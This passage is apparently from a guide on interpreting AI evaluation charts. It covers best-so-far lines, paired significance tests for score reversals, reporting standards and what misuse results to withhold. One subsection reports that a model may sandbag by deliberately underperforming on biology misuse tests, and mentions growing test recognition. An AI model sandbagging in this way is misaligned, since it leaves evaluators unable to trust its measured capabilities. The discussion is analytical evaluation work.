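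A more serious concern is that growth over the whole period from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. METR itself gives this warning, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR's chart shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold speed-up implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the company's normal rate were 20, the speed-up would be only about 1.45-fold. Nostalgebraist suggests that the baseline could be low because Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI, which sped up in 2024, from large-scale training of reasoning models. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, but attributes most of the present acceleration to AI.

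The estimate also depends on which models are included. Thezvi notes that it was about 1.7-fold in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model and rose to 1.9-fold when METR added newer internal models. A chart of only public releases would therefore miss part of the change.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and subsets of models. A sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data well. This has different implications for the future. Suppose normal growth is 15 points a year. A 5-point jump plus 25 points of steady growth gives 30 points in a year, the same as a clean doubling of the rate. The following year brings 25 points in one case and 30 in the other, and the speed-up is 1.7-fold or 2-fold.

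Some of the larger figures use a different baseline. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff who used the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure compares individual work with and without AI, whereas the 1.9 figure compares the company's progress with its own past. Infobae reports that METR treated the survey answers as very weak evidence.

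Small differences matter when a policy depends on a round number. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Both statements can be true, but "about 2" would have been more informative, because the uncertainty is far larger than 0.03. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

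Readers can try other breakpoints and reference periods on the public AECI chart, as dprkay did, but they can't run similar checks on METR's conclusion about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

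## Finding and testing reversals

Anthropic's speed-up calculation left out Claude Opus 4.7 because the model set no record. Many published trend lines also leave out every weaker successor because they run through record scores only. A reader checking whether a newer model scores worse than its predecessor needs the scores below the line, and then has to judge whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.

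### What a best-so-far line shows

A best-so-far line plots the highest score reached by each date, so for models A to F it runs 30, 41, 55, 55, 62, 62 and the falls to D and F disappear. This is often the right measure for misuse, because someone who wants the most capable model after D's release can still use C. If C is a closed model and its developer withdraws it, though, the line overstates what people can get. The line also hides how new models compare with the record holder, because a flat stretch looks the same whether they are slightly worse, much worse, or don't exist.

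The step lines in AISI's trends report suit its purpose, which was to illustrate broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers. AISI also ran most tasks ten times per model, so its record scores depend less on one lucky run. A tester who wants to show both the trend and the individual models can plot every model as a point and draw the step line over the points.

### Luck pushes the line up

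If five models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.5 points above the models' true level. This bias grows as the tester includes more models.

| Equally able models tested | Average height of the best score above the truth (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 |

A best-so-far line through the five models would therefore rise by 3.5 points on average, although nothing had improved. These figures assume independent errors. Models that take the same questions have partly shared errors, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores. If their scores were as closely correlated as C's and D's are in the example below, the bias for five models would be about 2.1 points.

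The bias stays small when progress is fast, because a much better model soon replaces a lucky record. It grows when progress stalls and many similar models could set the record, so the line tends to make a plateau hard to see.

Comparing later models with the record also makes them look worse than they are. A sixth model with the same ability as the first five has a five in six chance of scoring below the record, and on average it will score 3.5 points below it. A fall from a record holder to its successor is therefore weaker evidence of a reversal than a fall between two models that the tester chose in advance.

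Human baselines can have the same bias. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. If experts' results on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two attempts is on average 5.6 points above the mean, and the best of four is 10.3 points above it.

One remedy is to move the line only when a new score beats the record by a clear margin. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) discusses a rule of this kind called the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed for public leaderboards. With a margin of 5 points, the line for the six models doesn't change. With a margin of 8 points, E's score of 62% doesn't count as a record and the line stops at 55%. A wide margin excludes more lucky scores but takes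 longer to register real gains, and the line still never falls.

The Ladder also limits how much developers can learn from a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores per model. In simulated attacks on four test suites, they submitted thousands of systems that switched between two language models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to build a final one. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When it also revealed results by task, this happened in 95% of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. A private misuse test that each developer takes once or twice is much less exposed to it.

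### Curves that cannot fall

A smooth curve can hide a reversal as completely as a step line if the tester doesn't let it fall. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, the computing power used in the first main stage of training. They use the four-parameter logistic described earlier, with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. They don't let its steepness or the height of its rise go below zero, so the curve can never fall. If scores fell steadily as compute increased, the closest fit would be a flat line.

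They also fit the curve to the 98th percentile of scores instead of the average. The fit penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so a group of weak new models hardly moves the curve.

This is a reasonable choice for their question, and they tested it against an alternative that can fall, which fits a separate constant to each range of compute. On later models, the share of scores below the S-curve missed its 98% target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the separate constants. But in their raw data, base models, which have had no training after pretraining, often scored lower with more compute than others did with less. The curve describes what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, and it would mislead anyone who used it to predict a particular model's score.

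Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the curves hold over time. They fitted the curves to one period and counted how many models in the next period scored below them. On four of six tests, the share stayed within 2 points of the 98% target. This check detects progress well but can miss a decline, because even if every later model scored far below the curve, the share would be 100%, only 2 points from the target.

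A curve fitted to record scores, such as Krakauer's in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, has the same limitation even if its formula allows a fall, because record scores never fall.

### Is the fall from C to D real?

Model C answered 165 of 300 questions correctly and model D answered 150. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.55 × 0.45/300 + 0.50 × 0.50/300) = 4.1 points

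The 5-point fall is then about 1.2 standard errors, which luck could easily produce.

However, both models answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison is more informative:

| | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C right | 130 | 35 |
| C wrong | 20 | 115 |

On 245 questions the models got the same result, so these questions contribute nothing to the difference. The fall comes entirely from the other 55. If b is the number that only C got right, c the number that only D got right and n the total, the standard error is

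√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 35, c = 20 and n = 300, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the 5-point fall is about 2.0 standard errors. Its 95% interval is 0.2 to 9.8 points.

We can also use the exact form of McNemar's test, which treats the 55 questions as coin tosses. If the models were equally good, each question would be as likely to favour C as D, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would happen about 6% of the time. The fall is probably real, but the evidence is borderline.

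The published averages can't reveal any of this. All the rows below have the same raw scores, 55% and 50%.

| Only C right | Only D right | Standard error (points) | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 80 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 35 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Successive models from one developer often succeed and fail on the same questions, so a paired comparison usually helps detect a fall. For the same reason, overlapping error bars don't rule one out. The 95% intervals for C and D overlap in every row, even the last, where the fall is very clear.

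The drop from E to F is much weaker evidence. F got six fewer questions right, which is 0.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. Even if the models disagreed on only 20 questions, with E right on 13 and F right on 7, the drop would be about 1.3 standard errors.

### Repeated runs and larger tests

A model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Repeated runs average out this randomness, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. A different set of questions on the same topic might have suited D better.

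Suppose each source accounts for half the variance in the comparison of C and D. Ten runs of each model would reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.8, and a hundred runs would barely improve on that. If the fall were still 5 points, it would then be 2.7 standard errors. Beyond that, the tester needs more questions. (If the tester cares only about these 300 tasks and not about the wider topic, the choice of questions is no longer a source of error, and more runs keep helping.)

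The tester should rerun both models. Rerunning only D and keeping its better score gives D two chances to be lucky. Averaging D's scores instead is unfair to D if C was the record holder, because C's single score is probably a little too high.

A test can also be too small to detect a real fall, so finding no significant fall on a short test does not rule out a substantial one. If D's true level were 5 points below C's and the models disagreed about as often as they do here, a single run on 300 questions would give a result beyond 1.96 standard errors only about half the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 570 questions.

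Questions that share material carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. If ten questions concern the same experiment, one error about it may cause a model to get all ten wrong. The tester should then resample whole groups of related questions, because the formula above treats each question as independent evidence.

### Looking for falls on many tests

If a tester compares two equally good models on 20 independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one score will fall by more than 1.96 standard errors. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 2.5%, the tester has to require a fall of about 3.0 standard errors on each test. The fall from C to D would not meet that threshold.

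That threshold is strict and will miss some real falls. It often works better to use the 20 tests to find possible falls, then try to confirm each one on new questions. A team that cares about one particular test can name it in advance, and then doesn't need to correct for the other 19.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how the result will be used. A false alarm on a capability test wastes some engineers' time, but a developer who wrongly concludes from a misuse test that a model has become less dangerous may relax its safeguards. A fall on a misuse test should therefore be confirmed before anyone acts on it.

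### When the test changed and the model did not

A fall in scores can be far larger than chance would explain and still have nothing to do with the models' ability. Earlier sections described falls caused by refusals or new filters. Changes in prompts, tools, token budgets or test versions can also cause a fall.

The software built around a model can affect its score more than a new model generation does. AISI found that in late 2024 the best such software raised average success on SWE-bench, a coding test, by almost 40% compared with the same kind of model in a simple set-up. Historically, even the newest models in the simple set-up did not match the previous generation's best agent. A chart that compared the old model in its best agent with the new model in a simple set-up would therefore show a decline even though models had improved.

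Scoring rules change as well, sometimes within a day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from about 2.9 to 4.7. A tester who copies scores from such pages should record the date and take both models' scores from the same version of the page.

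Changing a test's questions can make a rise look like a fall. Suppose a test's owner removes 60 easy questions from the running example, all of which model F had answered correctly. A successor then scores 54% on the remaining 240. This looks like a fall of 6 points from F's published 60%, but F scores 50% on those 240 questions, so the successor is 4 points better. The tester can work this out from F's stored answers without running F again.

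Testing whether a change in prompts, tools or budgets caused a reversal requires a new run. The simplest check is to run the old model in the new set-up. If its score drops to its successor's level, the set-up is responsible. Running both models in both set-ups is better, because a new prompt may suit one model and not the other.

### Swings within one developer's models

In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected published scores for 34 models from ten developers on two tests, SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). He fitted a line that predicts the science score from the coding score, then classified each model as stronger in coding or in reasoning by its distance from the line. He concludes that Anthropic's models swing between the two.

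| Model | Coding score (%) | Science score (%) | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 83.4 | −2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 74.1 | −13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 91.3 | +3.5 |

Reading the science scores from top to bottom mixes two separate product lines, Sonnet and Opus, of which Opus is the larger model. Read that way, the score drops by 12.9 points and then rises by 17.2. The score rises by 4.3 points within the Opus line but falls by 9.3 within the Sonnet line, and the Sonnet fall is the reversal that needs an explanation.

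GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so 9.3 points is about 2.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain it. A difference in set-up is a more plausible explanation, because Amin took his scores from developers' documents and public leaderboards instead of running the models himself. In his data, giving the same GPT-5.4 model more computing power moved it 7.8 points relative to the line. Sonnet 4.6 also lies inside his 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points, so it isn't an outlier by his measure.

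Amin's other main example seems to come from confusing two tests. He reports that DeepSeek moved from reasoning towards coding over four releases, starting from science scores of 66.2% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 75.9% for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists those figures under a different test, MMLU-Pro, and gives 41.3% and 59.1% for GPQA Diamond. With the GPQA Diamond scores, V2.5 moves from 11.2 points above Amin's line to 13.7 below it, and V3 from 8.0 above to 8.8 below, so the releases no longer show a steady shift towards coding.

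Both of these swings need a check of the original scores before anyone looks for a cause in how the companies train their models.

### Falling back to chance on TASTE

A later model can also score lower than an earlier one on a test where no model had clearly shown any ability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. The model sees two proposals and must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The test has 92 pairs, and guessing scores 50% on average. In August 2026, 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%.

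On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of 5.2 points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would average about 60% and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the observed range. Fable 5 is narrowly above chance when judged alone, but this is much weaker evidence of ability given that it was the best of 19. However, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. These gains are some evidence of real ability, although both comparisons use the same pairs.

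In November 2026, Sarah Wang published *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, a rerun with newer models. Two of these scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These scores are lower than Fable 5's 60%, but they don't establish that models had good research judgement in August and lost it by November. A fall from 60% to 50% on 92 pairs is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent, and the 60% was the highest of many scores.

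A score far enough below 50% would mean that the model was consistently choosing the researchers' less preferred proposal rather than guessing. It would have picked up on something relevant and drawn the wrong conclusion. Baig and colleagues found one possible cause. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. With the question hidden, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A model that follows the question more closely could score lower for that reason alone.

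The gap between models and people is better supported than any change among the models. Fable 5 was 17 points below the human estimate, or about 2.5 standard errors counting the uncertainty in both figures. The human figure also has limits, because it measures agreement among ten researchers, who had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

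On a scale from chance to the human estimate, Fable 5 gets 37% and a model with a raw score of 41% gets −33%, which clipping would raise to zero. The result doesn't extend to research judgement in general. On *TasteVal*, where systems choose useful experiments instead of predicting researchers' preferences, the best model beat the expert baseline, even though that baseline was the best human attempt on each task.

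### A small fall on biology tests

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi, 2026) reports a reversal in misuse testing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models "regressed slightly" on tests for the company's "High" biological risk level but improved a little overall on tests for the more severe "Critical" level. OpenAI still classified both models as High.

Zvi raises the possibility of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. AISI's trends report found that models could sometimes sandbag when instructed to, but had no evidence by late 2025 that they did so spontaneously. Nothing in the small fall in biology itself points to sandbagging, and ordinary variation is a simpler explanation.

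The paired test can't distinguish a model that has become less capable from one that is holding back on purpose, because either would produce a statistically significant fall in the score. More runs would make the fall more certain without showing its cause. The tester would need other evidence, such as whether the score recovers after training that rewards the model for correct answers.

### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

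The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, sought tasks on which larger models reliably do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 tasks the contest produced. One asks a model to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models had memorised the saying better and were more likely to give the familiar ending.

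Many of these falls turned out to be temporary. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested larger models on the same 11 tasks. Performance kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose again on six, and rose throughout on one. A tester who extended the trend from the bottom of the U would have wrongly predicted further decline.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern for inference budgets. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, they built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, for instance because irrelevant details in a simple counting question distracted them. A best-so-far line over budgets would hide this fall too, because it would show the accuracy a user could get by choosing the best budget for each task. A user who always chose the largest budget would get lower accuracy.

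## Publishing a curve and checking someone else's

A reader can find a reversal only if the tester has published the scores on both sides of it, which charts often leave out. A reader with the raw scores can calculate percentiles, capped scores or a best-so-far line, but can't recover the raw scores from any of these. Testers should therefore publish the raw scores and treat the chart as an addition.

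### Publishing a curve in eight steps

1. Publish a table of raw scores, with the number of questions as well as the percentages.
2. Include every model tested, not only those that set a record. If a result is unusable, name the model and give the reason.
3. Give the lower and upper references, their sources and their uncertainty.
4. Print the formula with its numbers filled in, and report how many scores any cap or floor changed.
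5. State the test version, tools, token budget, safeguards, test date and number of runs for each model.
6. Report the refusal rate, the score with refusals counted as zero and the refusal-corrected score.
7. Draw any fitted curve over the visible points, and mark where extrapolation begins, for instance with a dashed line.
8. Show the same data with at least one other reasonable reference.

The set-up details in step 5 matter because two testers can get very different results from nominally the same test. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the difference at up to 20 percentage points, which is more than any gain between neighbouring models in the running example. NAAIMES recommends the same scoring rules for every model, but accepts different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers who adjust a prompt during testing should record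 each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

Every score also needs an interval. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The guide adds that a rival with 87 may be no better, because the intervals overlap. That warning is sensible, but when both models answered the same questions, overlap alone doesn't establish whether one is better. For each pair of neighbouring models, a tester can let readers run a paired test by also publishing how many questions only the older model got right and how many only the newer one did. For C and D these counts are 35 and 20, and publishing them reveals nothing about the questions.

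For step 8, the most useful second reference is the one most likely to change the headline. If the headline is that models have reached twice the expert score, the second version of the chart should set a perfect score to 1. When both scales are fixed and linear, both versions show the same reversals, so the second is for testing claims about multiples and about how far models still have to go.

Most of this fits in a caption. For the running example, with some invented details about the set-up, it could read:

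> The chance-corrected score is (raw score − 25%) / 75%. The curve includes all six models released so far. Each model was run once, and none refused a question. Version 1 of the test has 300 questions, and the models had no tools and 20,000 tokens per question. Bars show 95% intervals for the choice of questions. Nine experts averaged 40% (95% interval 33–47%). Raw scores are in the table.

### What reporting standards cover

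*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting question-based tests in chemistry and biology, and several match the steps above. Developers have to state the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. For full credit, they must give the numbers in text, in a table or on a clearly labelled graph. All of this has to appear in one document, so a human baseline reported only in the test's original paper doesn't count.

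The standard lets developers choose their summary statistics but describes the mean and maximum as likely to be the most informative in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, and the maximum shows the most worrying result, which matters if a single dangerous answer could do harm. But a maximum is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In one of the standard's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run scores 68.8%. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs would average about 60% and the best of 100 about 68%, with no change in the model.

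Developers without a human baseline must offer some other comparison. The standard warns that comparing models only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each release looks much like the last while the absolute level becomes a cause for concern. This is another reason to print raw scores on any chart that uses another model as its reference.

None of the 28 criteria requires a normalisation formula, the uncertainty of a fitted endpoint or a list of the models missing from a trend chart. One does require developers to flag scoring details that readers would not expect, which could include a formula. But a developer could meet every criterion and publish a best-so-far line that hides a fall. The NAAIMES guidance does not fill this gap because it excludes the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments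 on the American standards agency's draft guidance until March 2026, says consistent practices in the field are only beginning to emerge.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. All three auditors had helped write the standard. The developers published their reports before it existed, so the audit shows how far normal practice was from the standard rather than how well developers follow it.

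All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Readers therefore can't plot an expert-relative score with error bars from any one report.

OpenAI used a version of the test in which models pick a single correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, where a model has to find every correct answer, the test's designers later measured 35% for o1 and 44% for o3. A curve from o1 to o3 would therefore be flat using OpenAI's figures but rise by 9 percentage points using the designers' figures.

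Reed and colleagues had the same problem when they added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But the researchers note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favours Gemini.

### A profile instead of one score

A tester can also avoid combining results that measure different things. FUSE, the framework from Jin and colleagues, reports a profile with three entries:

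- knowledge, estimated from 3,773 multiple-choice questions
- defence, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model and its filters hold up over a conversation with an automated adversary
- harm, a pair of numbers: the share of harmful requests that get no compliant answer, and the average severity of the answers that the model does give, from 0 to 100.

These numbers have different units, and a high value is good for some and bad for others, so Jin and colleagues never add them up. They multiply the two harm figures to get an expected harm per request, but they keep it out of the profile. They calculate it in both ways described earlier, once counting every missing answer as zero and once counting only explicit refusals as zero. The table's figures are all theirs except the last one for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is calculated from its refusal rate.

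| Model | Requests without a compliant answer | Severity of answers | Expected harm, all missing answers as zero | Expected harm, only refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 75.7 | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 78.0 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 72.8 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

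A single expected-harm score would not show how much a model's ranking depends on counting empty replies as safe, or how often the model answers and how severe its answers are. Claude Opus 4.8 has the second-lowest expected harm of the five models when empty replies count as safe, and the highest when they don't. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo have almost identical expected harm when all missing answers count as zero, but V4-Pro answers fewer requests and gives more severe answers.

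The profile also shows a reversal. On the biology questions, accuracy fell from 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 78.4% for Opus 4.8, a drop of about five standard errors if the runs are independent. On the chemistry questions, it rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. The average of the two subjects rose by about half a point, so a chart of the average would show slight progress. The drop in biology could reflect less knowledge or a stricter filter, because the scoring counts an empty reply as a wrong answer.

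The language model that graded the severity of answers gave scores 18.4 points higher on average than three human experts did, while the 12 models that Jin and colleagues tested all fall within a range of 8.6 points. They use the scores only to rank models, and even the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain. A profile also requires regulators to decide how much each entry matters when one model knows more and another refuses less. A single score would already combine the entries, but wouldn't show how they were weighted.

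### What to withhold, and what can still be published

Testers have good reasons to hold back some misuse results. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes three levels of information: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. Under this scheme, testers share information more widely only if they are confident that it won't give people dangerous knowledge or draw attention to dangerous ideas.

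A chart that names the most capable models and shows how rarely they refuse could also help someone choose a model for an attack. This is a serious objection to naming models, but it applies equally to raw and normalised scores, because both put the models in the same order. Readers can also work out the raw scores from the normalised ones if they know the references, and if the tester withholds the references, readers can't check the chart. Withholding the overall raw scores behind a normalised misuse curve therefore makes the curve much less useful to honest readers and adds almost no security.

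Scores on narrow topics or single questions are riskier to publish, because they could show where a model would be most helpful to an attacker. They could also help developers train to the test. SecureBio reports only overall summary statistics for this reason. It also keeps some tasks private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest, since a gap could mean the other tasks have leaked. One overall score gives a developer little to train on, although repeated testing reveals more each time, as Allouah and Duchi showed with simulated leaderboards.

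Developers could withhold details to hide bad results, so it matters who decides what is withheld. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports, but does not let them remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer can show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

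These proposals suggest a division like the following for a misuse curve:

| Material | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|
| Overall raw scores, with intervals and numbers of questions and runs | everyone |
| References, formula and refusal rates | everyone |
| Number of questions that only one of two models got right | everyone |
| One example question with hazardous details removed | everyone |
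| Results by narrow topic or by question | vetted experts and government institutes |
| Full questions and model outputs | vetted experts and government institutes |
| Held-out tasks | the tester |

The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing a redacted example question of this kind. Jin and colleagues follow a similar split, publishing summary tables and keeping question banks and raw outputs under controlled access. In a February 2026 blog post about a meeting of the international network, AISI described the question of what evaluators should share as open.

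Adding tables, refusal rates and alternative scales can confuse readers. A busy official may look at only one chart, and a partisan reader can pick whichever of four panels suits them. If the normalised scale is a fixed linear rescaling of the raw scores, the tester can show the raw scores on a second vertical axis instead of in another panel. In the running example, chance-corrected scores of 0, 20, 40 and 60% line up with raw scores of 25, 40, 55 and 70%.

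The curve drawn with another reference can go in an appendix, unless it changes the main conclusion, in which case readers need to see it next to the main chart. Choosing the main reference before seeing the results stops the tester from picking the most flattering one.

### The GPT-5 launch chart

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) points out that the bar for a GPT-5 score of 52.8% was taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) notes that the 69.1% bar was also the same height as one for 30.8%. Drawn to scale, the 69.1% bar would have been more than twice as tall as the 30.8% bar, and the 52.8% bar would have been about three-quarters as tall as the 69.1% bar. Another chart in the presentation,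 about deception, showed a shorter bar for 50.0 than for 47.4.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the charting error a "mega chart screwup", and Futurism's *Off the Charts* reports that OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. Viewers could catch the error because OpenAI had printed the raw scores on the bars. If the same error had been in an unlabelled line of normalised scores, nobody outside the company could have found it from the chart.

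The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on evaluation methods, responded with a list of common faults in AI charts: no sign of uncertainty, cropped axes, selective reporting and missing context. It is also working on standard documentation for test results and a shared format for test logs. *Evaluation Cards*, which presents the documentation, aims to help readers trace a combined score back to its evidence and see what a report leaves out. The list of faults doesn't include changed references or fitted endpoints, so readers have to check for those separately.

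### Checking a chart from its published points

Suppose a chart headlined "AI is 80% of the way to mastering the test" shows four models from the running example: A at 0.00, B at 0.28, C at 0.63 and E at 0.80. A smooth curve runs through the points and reaches almost 1.0 two releases later. According to the caption, 0 is the first model tested and 1 is an estimated maximum, but the caption doesn't include raw scores.

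The reader first has to find the references. If the developer has announced raw scores for two of the models, these are enough. With s₁ and s₂ as the raw scores and z₁ and z₂ as the normalised ones,

h − f = (s₂ − s₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

f = s₁ − z₁(h − f)

The developer gives 41% for B and 62% for E. The gap between the references is then 21/0.52, or about 40 points. This puts the lower reference at about 30% and the upper one at about 70%. It is best to use two models with very different scores, because rounding on the chart matters less. (An expert-relative chart is easier, since it needs only the expert score.)

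The formula s = f + z(h − f) then gives the other raw scores. C comes out at about 55%, which matches the developer's own figure of 55%. A mismatch would suggest either that the chart's references changed between models, the problem Reflection warned about with Beam's scores, or that the developer and the chart-maker ran the test differently.

The chart also omits models D and F, which are on the developer's release list and scored 50% and 60% on the same test. On the chart's scale, those scores are 0.50 and 0.75. Including them shows that scores fell twice and that the newest model is below the peak. A paired test can check whether those falls are larger than chance would produce.

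The last check is to redraw the chart with other references. An estimated maximum of 70% is suspect because, as shown earlier, even all six scores can't rule out 90%.

| Model | Raw score (%) | Chart's scale, 30% to 70% | First model to 90% | Chance to perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| B | 41 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| C | 55 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| D (missing) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
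| E | 62 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| F (missing) | 60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The data don't support the headline, because E could be 80%, 53% or 49% of the way to one, depending on the scale. They also don't support the date at which models reach the maximum, since it comes entirely from the extrapolated part of the curve. But on every scale in the table, models improved a great deal from A to F, and the gain from C to E was half the gain from B to C.

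The rebuilt scores also show that every model from C onwards is well above the expert average of 40% (0.25 on the chart), which the chart-maker didn't claim. B's lead of one point is too small to count, given the uncertainty in the expert score. A better headline would be "Latest model answers 60% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for experts".

### A reader's checklist

- Find the raw scores that the chart maps to zero and one, and where they came from.
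- Use a known raw score to check that the references stayed the same for every model.
- Convert the points back to raw scores.
- Compare the models on the chart with the developers' release lists.
- Check that refusals, safeguards, tools and budgets were treated alike.
- Separate the observed points from the fitted and extrapolated parts of the line.
- Recalculate the headline with another reasonable reference.
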